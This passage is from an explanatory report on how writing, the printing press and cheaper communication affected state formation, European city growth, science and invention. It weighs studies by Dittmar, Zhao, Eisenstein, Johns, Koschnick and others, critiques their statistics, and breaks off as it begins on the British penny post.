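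The political scientist David Stasavage studied a much wider range of societies in a 2021 chapter on the origins of the state. As Benati and colleagues summarise it, he found that writing was about as strongly linked to the presence of a state as the land's suitability for cereals was. Writing seemed to help by making bureaucrats and formal tax collection possible. Federico and Bisin (2021), in *Merger or acquisition?*, present the chapter as an example of a cross-section, a comparison of different places at roughly one time. Most of his observations date from 1800 to 1950, some 5,000 years after the first states. By then many peoples had got writing from a neighbouring state or one that had conquered them, so the link is weak evidence of whether writing or the state came first.

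Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate the order in which traits appeared. Grain farming probably came before states and made later taxation more likely. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes. This suggests that writing and states are linked partly because states encouraged writing. However, Opie and Atkinson warn that their model's assumptions limit what it can show about causes and that some of the samples are small.

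### Empires without a script

States existed before writing, and some large ones never adopted it. The Asante built one such state in West Africa, and the Inca ruled another that stretched from today's Ecuador to central Chile. The Inca kept their accounts on quipus, bundles of knotted cords that trained specialists could read.

In Shin and colleagues' sample, the Inca region of Cuzco is the only one in the Americas that crossed the Information Threshold. Its second score in 1500 was extremely low, at −2.26, which means it had far less writing and money than its size would suggest. The researchers think most societies in the Americas stayed small because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads, and so never needed elaborate records. The Inca were a partial exception because they had llamas. The sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, which would be the obvious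 places to check this explanation.

Kohler and colleagues count knotted cords as a form of writing. If that is right, the Inca fit the rule that large states need durable records, but those records need not be in script. Officials need to know how many people an empire has and what they owe, and knots can store numbers. It is less clear that knots could have recorded a medical treatise or a geometrical proof in a form that a stranger could learn from. Script may therefore matter less for governing than for accumulating other kinds of knowledge.

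### Writing and the rate of invention

None of these studies measures invention. Counting inventions before and after writing would be difficult, because a literate society leaves records of ideas that an illiterate one might also have had. Farming, pottery and metalworking all began without writing, and for centuries after writing appeared, most craftsmen could not have read written instructions.

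There are still good reasons to expect an effect. In Lewis and Laland's simulations, knowledge built up only when a society lost few enough of its skills, and writing protects at least the skills that are written down. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued in 1950 that writing enabled clerks to develop arithmetic, geometry and astronomy. Astronomy is the most persuasive example because some patterns in the sky take more than a lifetime to establish. Babylonian astronomers kept dated records of eclipses for centuries and worked out that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years. Those records began in the 8th century BCE, roughly 2,500 years after the first tablets at Uruk.

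## Did printing make European economies grow faster?

In 1440 European scribes still made books one copy at a time, but by 1500 printers had largely replaced them. Cities that got a printing press early probably grew faster over the next century than similar cities without one, though this effect is much less certain than the best-known estimates suggest. Economists have found no clear rise in productivity for Europe as a whole.

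### How much cheaper did books become?

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* reports that a copyist could write about 3,000 words of plain text a day, so one Bible took 136 days. It also compares prices from 1483, when the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins for about 20 pages of Plato's *Dialogues* and delivered 1,025 copies. A scribe might have charged one florin to copy the same pages once, which would make the press about 341 times cheaper per copy.

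Book prices fell by far less in the two sets of figures Dittmar relies on. In England, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, real book prices fell by 75 percent between 1450 and 1530 and then settled at about a third of their level before Gutenberg. For the Netherlands, Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated that prices fell by two-thirds by 1500 and then halved over the next three centuries.

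Besides copying, the price of a book had to cover paper, binding, transport, unsold copies, and the press itself. A full set of printing equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. If copying made up 70 percent of the price of a manuscript, even free copying would have lowered the price by only 70 percent.

Most print runs were also shorter than Ripoli's. Historians usually put the average at about 100 copies in the 1450s and 500 by 1500. If Ripoli's fee mainly paid for setting the type, which takes the same work for any number of copies, then for a run of 100 a scribe would have charged only about 33 times as much per copy as a printer. And a printer with no rival in town could keep part of the saving.

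The economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues that printers had reason to make shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate readers, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025). If so, prices fell partly because the books were shorter and simpler. An article for the LSE by Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold supports this. They found that book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7 percent a year after adjusting for differences in content, illustrations and other features. Over 50 years, that is a fall of 70 percent without the adjustment and 58 percent with it.

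Over 100 years, the same rates would give falls of 91 and 82 percent. This conflicts with the English figures, in which prices stopped falling around 1530. It would be useful to know which is right, because a price that drops once and levels off suggests a single improvement, while a steady fall over a century suggests that printers kept getting better at their trade.

Book production also grew faster after printing. Using Eltjo Buringh and van Zanden's estimates of Western European book output, AI Impacts found that output doubled about every 104 years before printing and about every 43 years afterwards. Annual growth rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percent.

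These figures are rough, especially for manuscripts. Buringh and van Zanden started from a sample of surviving manuscripts and made many corrections for places and periods that the sample represents badly. AI Impacts considers the results extremely unreliable. The printed totals are somewhat more reliable, though probably too low. Buringh and van Zanden counted the editions in library catalogues, which leave out editions with no surviving copies, and multiplied by a cautious guess at the print run. If they missed a larger share of the manuscripts than of the printed books, the real acceleration was smaller than it looks.

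The evidence on early prices is also weak. Clark found only 32 English price quotations from before 1450, for manuscripts that varied in size and quality. They suggest that prices had already dropped around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment, so printing may have continued a longer decline. Books became much cheaper and more plentiful after 1450, but nobody can say precisely how far this departed from the earlier trend.

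### Did cities with presses grow faster?

Between 1450 and 1500, printers set up in 205 of the 1,811 cities in Dittmar's records. Italy had 56 of the cities with presses, Germany 40 and England 3. Many important places had no press, including Bordeaux, Marseilles and Dublin. Of Europe's 100 largest cities, 40 had none.

A press could help its own city more than others because books were hard to transport. Thomas Platter, who later became a printer, described schooling without printed books in the early 1500s. Nine teachers lectured at the same time in one room. They had to dictate each text before explaining it, and the pupils went home with thick bundles of notes. Printing shops also brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together, and attracted translators, students and paper mills.

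Dittmar compared population growth in cities that had a press by 1500 with growth in cities that didn't. The adjusted figures below allow for a city's country, size, political institutions and number of editions printed per person, and for whether it was a capital or had a port, a navigable river, a university or a Roman past. All figures are in log points. The standard error shows roughly how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and economists usually take an effect seriously only if it is at least twice its standard error.

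| Period | Extra growth of printing cities, unadjusted | Adjusted | Standard error of adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | not given | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1500–1600 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1500–1700 | not given | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The adjusted estimate for 1500 to 1600 is the main result, and it amounts to about 21 percent more growth. The estimate for the previous century is small enough to be chance, so Dittmar concludes that printing cities had no earlier advantage. But the two estimates differ by only 0.12, and if their errors are unrelated, that difference has a standard error of about 0.10. On these figures alone, we can't rule out that printing cities were growing somewhat faster all along. The first presses may also have had an effect before 1500, since the average printing city got its press in 1476.

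A second set of estimates covers the same 202 cities from 1300 to 1800 and compares each city with its own past. The extra growth of printing cities was 0.34 between 1500 and 1600, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates for the century before (0.09) and the two centuries after (0.13 and 0.19) were not statistically significant. This strengthens the case that something changed around 1500.

Over three centuries, the advantage of printing cities shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07 without adjustment but grows to 0.30 with it. The two results differ mainly because printers preferred large cities, which tended to grow slowly. In the comparison for 1500 to 1800, printing cities started with about 22,000 people on average and the others with about 6,400. Dittmar's equation implies that this difference in size would, by itself, make the larger city grow by about 0.8 log points less over the three centuries.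 A printing city that grew as fast as smaller cities was therefore growing quickly for its size.

This adjustment is reasonable, but it is more than twice as large as the effect it helps to reveal, and it depends on good population figures for 1500. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, warns that data on early modern city sizes are often unreliable or incomplete. Random errors in these data would probably inflate the estimate. Suppose two cities are both recorded as having 10,000 people in 1500, and only one has a press. Since printers chose large cities, the one with the press is more likely to have really had 12,000. A correct count in 1600 will then make it seem to have grown faster.

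The advantage also varied widely between countries. Before adjustment, printing cities in Spain grew by 0.51 log points more than other Spanish cities between 1500 and 1600. The unadjusted advantage was only 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, which together had 61 of the 135 printing cities in this comparison. In the Netherlands, also before adjustment, printing cities grew by 0.19 log points less than other cities.

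War helps explain the Dutch figure, since the Netherlands were a battleground for much of the 16th century. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) depopulated many prosperous German cities, which is one reason Germany's printing cities had grown more slowly than its other cities by 1800. During that war, the output of German presses fell by about 80 percent. Dittmar points out that these were religious wars, and that presses had spread the Protestant ideas at issue. If printing helped cause the wars, the lost population is part of its effect on growth, not just bad luck.

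In the adjusted estimates, printing cities gained 0.19 log points in the first century, but only 0.07 more in the second and 0.04 in the third. The samples differ slightly and the margins of error are wide, but this looks more like a one-time gain spread over a century or two than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

### Did printers simply choose promising cities?

A city that lost few people to the Black Death, for example, might have been both a good market for books and likely to grow even without a press. Dittmar tried to avoid this problem by using distance from Mainz to predict which cities would have a press by 1500.

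Dittmar used cities' distance from Mainz to estimate how much an early press raised their growth. Among 410 cities, doubling the distance reduced the chance of an early press by about 4 percentage points and growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 0.02 log points. If distance affected growth only through printing, a press must have raised growth by about 0.02 divided by 0.04, or 0.5 log points. Dittmar's estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.58 log points, or about 79 percent more growth.

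This is three times the ordinary estimate. Dittmar suggests that the larger estimate may be more accurate, because having a press by 1500 is only a crude measure of how much a city used print, and cities near Mainz may have developed a richer print culture. Chance is a simpler explanation for the difference. The larger estimate is only 2.03 times its standard error of 0.29. Its 95 percent range runs from about 1 percent extra growth to about 215 percent, which easily includes the ordinary estimate of 21 percent.

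As a check, Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from five other cities. None of the estimates was significant. They were 0.08 for Venice, 1.20 for London, 2.21 for Wittenberg, −3.00 for Amsterdam and −14.25 for Paris. The Paris estimate can't be right, because it would mean that a press shrank a city by a factor of more than a million. Such estimates usually appear when distance barely predicts which cities got a press, because the calculation then divides by something close to zero. The check is good evidence that Mainz mattered for the spread of presses, but much weaker evidence about whether distance from Mainz affected growth in some other way.

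Zhao has made the most detailed criticism of this method. By 1480 there were presses in more than 120 cities across 12 present-day countries, so she doubts that distance from Mainz still determined which cities had one in 1500. She also notes that an early press doesn't predict whether a city's printing industry lasted. The University of Oxford's *Beyond Mainz* also reports that it is hard to find any connection between Mainz and a group of early Dutch editions, perhaps printed in Utrecht.

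Zhao objects on statistical grounds that nearby places tend to be alike, so distance from almost any place can seem to explain almost any outcome. She tested this with distance from Wittenberg, Luther's city, which other economists had used to predict which cities became Protestant. When she replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, distance from 24 of them also predicted which cities became Protestant. Being closer to Rome seemed to make a city more likely to turn Protestant, and the apparent effect was over three times as strong as for Wittenberg. In simulations where an idea spread from one point, distance from an unrelated point was statistically significant 94 percent of the time.

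Zhao did not rerun Dittmar's growth estimates, and one of Dittmar's results holds up well against her simulations. In them, two unrelated points put into the same equation usually both appeared to matter, but when one was the true centre, only that one did. When Dittmar put Mainz and Wittenberg in the same equation, only Mainz predicted which places had a press, as expected if printing spread from Mainz. However, Zhao's simulated world is much tidier than 15th-century Europe.

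Two of Zhao's other points are harder to answer. Dittmar's equation includes each city's latitude and longitude, which already determine its distance from Mainz, so the estimate depends on the exact mathematical form in which distance enters the equation. Zhao also cites a stricter recent test of whether an instrument predicts its target strongly enough. Dittmar's instrument has an F-statistic of about 21, which meets the old rule of thumb of at least 10 but not the new threshold of more than 100.

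Distance from Mainz therefore adds some support to the view that presses helped cities, but it is a poor guide to how much they helped. The estimate of 0.19 is more precise, but it is reliable only if Dittmar adjusted for everything important that attracted printers to a city.

### How much of Europe's urban growth was due to printing?

Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for at least 18 percent of European city growth between 1500 and 1600, and perhaps as much as 68 percent. The lower figure comes from three numbers. Of the 495 cities in the main comparison, 135 had presses. Each of these grew by an extra 0.19 log points, and the average city grew by 0.27. So:

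135/495 × 0.19 = 0.052

0.052 / 0.27 = 0.19

This gives 19 percent, and rounding could explain the difference from Dittmar's 18. Using 0.58 instead gives 59 percent, not 68. The 0.58 estimate comes from a different set of 410 cities, which probably had a different share of cities with presses or a different average growth rate.

Both figures depend on the assumption that a press in one city did not slow growth in another. This is a strong assumption because towns of the time grew by attracting migrants. Printing cities had 58 percent of the urban population in 1500. If presses had raised growth in those cities by 0.08 log points and lowered it elsewhere by 0.11, the gap in growth would still be 0.19, but printing would have accounted for almost none of Europe's overall urban growth.

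The truth is probably somewhere in between, because many migrants came from the countryside. A farm labourer who moved to a printing city added to Europe's urban population without shrinking another town. The move could also have raised total income if the labourer produced more in town. But population is only a rough guide to income, since people also move for safety, for poor relief or to be near a royal court.

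There may also be an error in the other direction. Zhao argues in the abstract posted by Marginal Revolution that printers specialised in different titles and traded them widely, which gave readers a wider choice of books. If so, towns without presses also benefited, and comparing them with printing cities would miss that part of the gain. Dittmar emphasises how expensive books were to transport, which would have kept most of the benefit local. Both can be true if scholars could order rare treatises from other countries while ordinary pamphlets and price lists stayed near the presses that printed them.

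### Ports, merchants and rival printers

Almost all the measured advantage was in ports. Among the 45 ports that Dittmar followed from 1300 to 1800, those with early presses grew by 1.39 log points more than the others between 1500 and 1600, which is roughly a fourfold difference. Among the 157 cities that were not ports, the difference was only 0.10 log points, with a standard error of 0.15.

However, only 16 of the ports had early presses. The other 67 printing cities show no clear benefit, so the overall result depends on those 16, in a century when overseas trade was transforming some ports for reasons unrelated to books. Dittmar found no general advantage for Atlantic ports after accounting for presses, but 45 ports are too few to separate the effects of printing and trade with much confidence. Still, printers don't seem to have picked ports because they were booming, since ports were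 slightly less likely than other cities to have an early press.

Ports might have gained the most because merchants there could use arithmetic every day, and arithmetic is among the easiest kinds of knowledge to write down. The first printed mathematics book in Europe, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, taught young men the sums they would need in business. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two accounts so that mistakes show up. Between 1480 and 1550, printers produced hundreds of such manuals, which taught readers to convert currencies and divide profits. Some had tables for working out interest or transport costs. Industrial skills, by contrast, still spread mainly when skilled workers moved.

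Dittmar and Seabold (2019) tested this explanation in *New media and competition* by looking at what each city printed. They collected records of more than 295,000 publications from 1454 to 1600 and picked out the merchants' manuals by hand. Cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600. No other kind of printing was reliably associated with growth, even though religious works made up 35 percent of everything printed.

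Growing commercial cities would also have bought more manuals, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers to separate cause from effect. Nearly 40 percent of printing cities had only one firm, and where there were several, they often agreed not to compete. The death of a master printer could break up such an arrangement. *New media, competition and growth* reports that a printer's firm usually produced much less after his death, but new firms then entered and the city ended up with more competition.

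When another printing firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent, according to the LSE article. Competing printers also tried to stand out by offering different books, and they published more merchants' manuals where the market for them became more competitive. So a city's access to useful books depended on how many printers it had, as well as on whether it had a press.

Dittmar and Seabold found that cities where printers of merchants' manuals died later grew faster, while the deaths of other printers had no effect on growth. Using the *Deutsche Biographie*, a biographical dictionary of notable Germans, they also found that where such a death had disrupted the local market, more of the people then in their late teens or early adulthood went on to succeed in business and the professions. There was no similar increase among clergy or nobles, which fits the idea that people were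 learning from the manuals.

The timing of a printer's death is close to random, so it is better evidence than distance from Mainz. But it works best for comparing the same city from one year to the next. Comparisons between cities over a whole century are less reliable, because only a city that already had a printer of merchants' manuals could lose one, and such cities were probably centres of trade to begin with. Outside the German-speaking lands, the researchers know of a death only if the firm survived it, but they found similar results for German-speaking cities alone, where they have records of all the deaths.

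### Why national figures show so little

Clark looked for an effect of printing on the productivity of the whole economy and found none. In a 2001 paper that Dittmar cites, he calls the effect "unmeasurably small". Books were a tiny part of the economy, and people did not buy enormously more of them when they became cheaper. Mokyr also argued in 2005 that the total effect was small.

Suppose households spent 0.1 percent of their income on books, and kept spending that share after the price fell by two-thirds. They would get three times as many books for the same money, a gain worth about 0.1 percent of their income to them. Spread over 50 years, that is 0.002 percent a year, which is too small to detect in 15th-century records.

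Dittmar objects that this counts only what readers saved and ignores what they did with the books. A merchant who learns bookkeeping from a manual may gain far more than the price of the manual, and so may his customers and partners. The objection is right, but it doesn't show that these wider gains were large enough to appear in national figures.

We can roughly estimate the effect on Europe's output by assuming that Dittmar's city estimates are correct. An extra 21 percent growth in cities with 58 percent of the urban population would have made Europe's towns about 12 percent larger by 1600. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that one European in ten lived in a town and that people produced twice as much there as in the countryside. If the additional townspeople all came from the countryside, total output would have been about 1.1 percent higher after a century, or 0.01 percent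 a year. Even with the estimate of 0.58, it would have been only about 4 percent higher.

Printing might also have made existing townspeople more productive. But in this example they produce less than a fifth of all output, so a 5 percent improvement would add less than 1 percent to the total. Clark's result and Dittmar's are therefore compatible. A press could have mattered a great deal to Lisbon or Antwerp and still barely changed average income across Europe, where most people farmed.

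Printing could have had a small effect on growth at first and a larger one later. Dittmar compares the puzzle to the one about computers, which had no visible effect on national productivity until the mid-1990s. The delay would have been far longer for printing, and over several centuries it is very hard to separate the effect of books from the effects of everything else that changed.

Baten and van Zanden (2008) did find a connection when they compared European countries over time. Countries that produced more books tended to have higher wages. As Dittmar notes, the wages came from an economic model rather than directly from records, so the result depends partly on what the model assumes about the causes of high wages. The comparison also can't show whether cheap books helped people earn more, because people with higher wages could afford more books, and a country with good schools would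 probably have had both.

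## Did printing speed up science and invention?

Few people in 16th-century Europe worked in science, so science could have changed a lot without visibly affecting national output. Universities began paying more for scientific teaching within a few years of getting access to printed books. But the best evidence that theory helped inventors comes from England in the mid-18th century, almost 300 years after Gutenberg.

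### Eisenstein's argument

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing was one of the causes of modern science. Before printing, scholars spent much of their energy finding and copying scattered manuscripts, according to Immortalista's summary, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (2022). Errors still accumulated in the texts over time, because each scribe copied the last one's mistakes and added new ones.

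Suppose each scribe makes ten new mistakes, and a book reaches its reader after ten rounds of copying. The reader's copy has about 100 mistakes, and a reader in another country has a different 100. A printer who makes ten mistakes while setting the type repeats the same ten in all 500 copies. Two distant readers can then discuss the same table on the same page, and if one of them finds a mistake, the correction applies to every copy. Eisenstein pointed out that authors such as Erasmus began to publish lists of errata, which would make no sense for manuscripts.

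She called this property typographical fixity and, in a passage that A Working Library quotes, described it as "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". It allowed texts that had deteriorated through repeated copying to improve over successive editions, because printers could correct errors that readers noticed and add their new observations.

Cheap copies also let a scholar compare several authorities and see where they disagreed. As Dittmar (2019) explains in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Eisenstein thought that this greatly increased the number of ways to combine existing ideas, and that printing brought university scholars into contact with people outside the university. In 1543, for example, Vesalius published an anatomy that listed errors in Galen, the ancient authority on the subject.

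Eisenstein did not expect printing to produce modern science at once. According to Lane Community College's *Elizabeth Eisenstein Features of Print Culture* (2017), she described the first century of printing as unfocused, with magic still closely tied to mathematics and the mechanical crafts. She also thought other causes contributed, calling printing "an agent, not the agent" of change (quoted in Trettien, *Eisenstein 1983*).

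### Could readers trust early printed books?

Adrian Johns, a historian of science, argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early print was much less reliable than Eisenstein supposed. Printers pirated, abridged and plagiarised one another's work. Dittmar quotes a witness in Venice in 1496 who complained that rivals stole proofs from the pressmen and rushed out their own edition before the original printer could finish. Unauthorised publishers copied Galileo's drawings of the moon so carelessly that good ones became hard to find.

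Eisenstein used the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe as an example of what fixity made possible, but Johns drew the opposite lesson. The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book* recounts that Tycho printed his observations on his own press and delivered them by hand to noblemen and universities. His readers could trust the books because he controlled every step, which few authors could afford to do.

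Johns (2006), reviewing David McKitterick's *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order*, describes uniform texts as something that communities of printers and readers had to achieve. McKitterick, a librarian with extensive knowledge of surviving early books, found that printing introduced much variation. Readers in the 16th and 17th centuries worried that presses were multiplying errors and producing more books than anyone could read.

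Eisenstein replied in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. According to Williams's *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (2004), she thought she and Johns agreed more than reviewers had suggested, but she objected that he treated the change from script to print as inconsequential. She also accused him of skipping over centuries and confusing the first printing shops with the industrial printing of 400 years later. Johns answered that he also considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history, and that he meant to supplement her book.

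Much of Johns's evidence shows how far early print fell short of modern print, but the comparison with manuscripts is more relevant to Eisenstein's argument. Even a pirated edition with poor diagrams was better than no copy. Johns is right, though, that printing gave readers no way of knowing which edition to trust. They still had to check, and Mokyr counts that effort as part of access cost.

The two accounts also suggest different timing. If the press itself was the main cause, science should have sped up within a few decades. If people first had to develop ways of making books trustworthy, the change should have been slower and more uneven.

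### Counting famous scientists

Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017), in *How the medium shapes the message*, looked for an effect of printing in two collections of biographies. One covers people with articles in more than 15 language editions of Wikipedia. The other covers more than 3,000 artists and scientists from standard reference works. In both, the number of listed people born each year, relative to world population, was flat for 1,500 years and then rose by more than half at about the time printing began. There was no such break for political and religious leaders.

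The researchers then compared 5,335 cities. Like Dittmar in his study of city growth, they used distance from Mainz to predict which cities had a press by 1500. They estimated how much a press raised the number of famous people born in a city up to 1550. The estimates below are in log points.

| People born in the city | Ordinary estimate | Estimate using distance from Mainz | Standard error of the Mainz estimate |
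|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.089 | 0.222 | 0.043 |
| Artists | 0.202 | 0.302 | 0.067 |
| Political leaders | 0.188 | 0.130 | 0.081 |

We can't tell from the Mainz estimates whether printing increased the number of famous scientists more than the number of political leaders. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues conclude that it produced more famous scientists and artists but not more political leaders, because their estimate for leaders could be due to chance. But the estimates for scientists and leaders differ by only 0.09, and that difference has a standard error of about 0.09 if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

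A second test covers only cities that got a press and again uses distance from Mainz. The researchers estimate that a city that got its press one year earlier had its first recorded scientist about 13 years earlier. At that rate, getting a press ten years earlier would have advanced the first scientist by 130 years, which is hard to believe. Distance from Mainz probably reflects something else about these cities, as Zhao warned it might.

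A more basic problem with counting famous people is that printing also affects who becomes famous. An astronomer whose book survives in many copies is much more likely to have a Wikipedia article than an equally good astronomer who left one manuscript. The researchers themselves mainly argue that each new medium changes whom history remembers, and they found that countries with more radios and televisions produced a larger number of famous performers and athletes, but not of famous scientists. The rise in famous scientists after 1450 could therefore reflect more science, better records of it, or both.

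### What universities paid for science

Payrolls avoid much of this problem because they list everyone a university employed, famous or not. Dittmar collected about 7,000 annual salaries from seven Italian universities between 1400 and 1599. Before printing, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled craftsman, and by the second quarter of the 16th century, twice as much.

Professors' pay rose most in scientific subjects, which in Dittmar's classification include medicine. The average science professor earned 2.1 times a skilled craftsman's wage before 1475 and 3.9 times after. For professors of other subjects, the average rose from 1.8 to 2.9 times. Comparing professors at the same university in the same quarter-century, Dittmar estimates that science professors' pay rose by about 31 percent (0.27 log points) relative to their colleagues' between 1450–1474 and 1475–1499. Their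 relative pay did not change significantly earlier in the century. Presses had reached most of these cities in the late 1460s and early 1470s.

The share of courses in scientific subjects also began to rise in the late 15th century, after a slight decline. Universities probably wanted more science, since a shortage of science teachers could have raised their pay but would not have led to more science teaching.

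Printing could have increased this demand by building authors' reputations. Authors earned little from their books because of piracy, but a well-known author could get a better post. In 1610 Galileo rushed his telescope observations into print because he feared someone else would publish first. In Dittmar's data, an Italian professor's pay nearly doubled, on average, after another publication in science or mathematics. That estimate is rough, partly because professors' names in university records are often ambiguous.

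The shift toward science wasn't just a continuation of earlier cultural change. Dittmar considers whether humanism, the revival of classical learning that was already changing Italian education, might explain the shift instead of printing. Before printing, pay for professors of rhetoric, poetry and classical languages had been rising faster than other professors' pay, but this trend weakened afterwards. The shift toward science also began before the Protestant Reformation.

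A more serious difficulty is that the early gains came mainly from medicine. In the arts faculties, where students learned mathematics and astronomy, science professors earned about the same as their colleagues until the early 1500s, when their pay moved sharply ahead. By then there was a war in Italy, and rulers needed mathematicians to design fortifications and calculate the flight of cannonballs. The economist Paul David has suggested this demand as a reason for the rise of science. Every university in the study was in a city that got a press at about the same time, so Dittmar has no university without access to printing for comparison.

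Salaries also measure what employers wanted, not what scientists discovered. To measure discoveries, Dittmar used a 1908 German handbook that lists 1,323 inventions and scientific advances between 1200 and 1650. Their number did not grow before 1450 but grew steadily afterwards, with larger increases in cities that had universities or royal courts. Dittmar calls these results preliminary and warns that printing may have preserved inventions that people would otherwise have forgotten.

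The payrolls are the best evidence that scholarship responded to printing within a generation. They support Eisenstein over Johns on timing, at least for universities. But higher pay for a professor of medicine doesn't show that people's health or tools improved.

### When did theory begin to help inventors?

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge of how nature works, such as the fact that air has weight, and prescriptive knowledge of how to do things, such as building a pump. He argues that for most of history, bursts of invention died out because neither kind did much to advance the other. In the 18th century they formed a feedback loop, in which better theory improved techniques and practical results corrected the theory or gave scientists new puzzles.

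For example, early theories of how water drives a waterwheel were usually wrong, but they gave engineers such as John Smeaton definite predictions to test with working models and careful measurements. The tests improved both the theory and the wheels. Traditional wheels had captured about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy, and the new designs captured 60 to 80 percent.

Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested how common such exchanges were. He used the titles of nearly 286,000 works, which were almost all of those printed in England or in English from 1600 to 1800. English title pages then averaged about 55 words and served as short summaries. He classed encyclopedias and works on physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry as propositional knowledge, and patents and works on trades, navigation and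 instruments as prescriptive knowledge.

Koschnick used a language model trained mostly on old texts to measure how similar the titles were in meaning. He counted a title as innovative if it resembled the next 20 years of work in its field more than it resembled earlier work. He also measured how much each title drew on the other kind of knowledge. A book on pumps, for instance, scored high if it was closer to recent physics than earlier books on pumps had been. He then tested whether titles that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were more innovative than others in the same field and year.

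Before 1720, practical works that drew more on theory were less innovative. The relationship turned positive in 1740–1759 and remained so in 1760–1779, when doubling the measure of borrowed theory went with an innovation score about 11 percent higher. Theoretical works gained nothing from practical knowledge before 1740, but by 1760–1779, doubling the measure of borrowed practice went with a score about 8 percent higher. For patents alone, borrowing from theory was clearly and positively associated with innovation only in 1760–1779.

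Bad theory could explain the early negative results, because printing could spread mistakes more cheaply too. Scholars who followed Aristotle held that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. In fact, it fails above about ten metres. Before Galileo explained that a structure's weight grows faster than its strength, builders who enlarged ships and bridges in simple proportion often saw them break.

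To check whether the result simply reflected writers' increasingly similar language, Koschnick repeated the test with 44 other subjects, such as poetry and law. None had as strong an association with innovation in 1760–1779. The result also held when another language model rewrote all the titles in a plainer style.

However, Koschnick's measure of innovation is weak for any single work. For patents from 1720 to 1799, its correlation with later citations is only 0.02, and for books, its correlation with the number of editions is 0.07. Even modern measures agree poorly (patent citations and patent values have a correlation of 0.11), and weak measures can still reveal a pattern across thousands of titles. But a title can resemble later ones because it started a fashion, whether or not its ideas were right. Koschnick also notes that his estimates are not growth rates. They suggest that borrowing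 had become productive, but they don't measure how much invention it caused.

*Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2015) used subscriptions to Diderot's *Encyclopédie* to estimate how many people in each French city were interested in advanced knowledge. Cities with more subscribers for their size grew faster after French industrialisation began, but not before. Literacy did not predict growth, although more literate cities were more developed to begin with. This suggests that a small, well-informed group mattered more for industry than widespread literacy. But subscribers already wanted such books, so the study can't separate the effect of the *Encyclopédie* from the effect of having those people in the city.

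### Why did it take three centuries?

Printing began around 1450, but patents and output in England did not start growing steadily until about 1760. Historians can interpret the delay in at least three ways.

The benefits of printing may have taken a long time to appear. McKitterick argues that those we associate with Gutenberg emerged over centuries, as people learned to produce and use printed books. Koschnick's results also fit a gradual change, since the harm from borrowing theory faded over more than a century before borrowing became beneficial. But Italian universities changed what they paid for within a generation, so we need to explain why workshops took so much longer. Perhaps scholars could use a book as soon as they could buy it, while engineers had to wait for theories good enough to help.

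Printing may have been one necessary condition among several, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself. Italy and Germany had far more early presses than England, yet sustained growth began in England. By the middle of the 18th century, England also had societies that brought scholars and practical people together. From 1740 to 1779, practical authors who belonged to the Society of Arts, founded in 1754 to promote useful knowledge, scored about 13 percent higher on borrowing from theory, and those who were fellows of the Royal Society, the leading scientific society, scored about 9 percent higher. Borrowing from theory was also associated with more innovation in works whose titles suggested precise measurement. Letters between scholars may have helped as well.

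It is harder to show that printing was necessary. No country in these studies industrialised without it, so they cannot show whether a country could have done so with only manuscripts, letters and travelling experts.

The third possibility is that printing mattered little. Some historians trace modern science to medieval universities and to Greek and Arabic learning, which had spread through Europe by the mid-14th century. If these were enough, science should already have been growing before 1450, but neither Dittmar's salary data nor his list of inventions shows such growth. The case for a small role is stronger in industry. Koschnick found no significant link between theory and innovation in textile patents, perhaps because inventors in that trade relied more on tinkering. Since textiles were central to the Industrial Revolution, much of it may have owed little to scientific books.

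The second interpretation fits the dates best. Printing seems to have changed scholarship fairly soon, but scholarship became useful to inventors only after theories, measurement and contact between scholars and inventors had improved. If so, comparing 16th-century cities with and without presses would miss most of printing's effect on invention.

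## Do cheaper letters, telegraphs, networks and libraries lead to more invention?

Printing spread over decades, so its effect on invention is hard to separate from everything else that changed in that time. British postage, by contrast, fell to a penny within six weeks, in the winter of 1839–40. Studies of that reform, and of later networks and libraries, mostly find that patenting rose by between a few percent and 20 percent in the places that gained access. The evidence that people exchanged more knowledge is stronger than the evidence that they invented more.

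### One penny to anywhere in Britain

Before the reform, British postage depended on the distance the carrier travelled and the number of sheets in the letter. A single sheet cost 4 pence for 15 miles and 9 pence for 80 to 120 miles, and the recipient usually paid. The government had raised the rates repeatedly to help pay for the Napoleonic Wars. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) reports that a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, or 10 to 20 percent of a professor's daily earnings.

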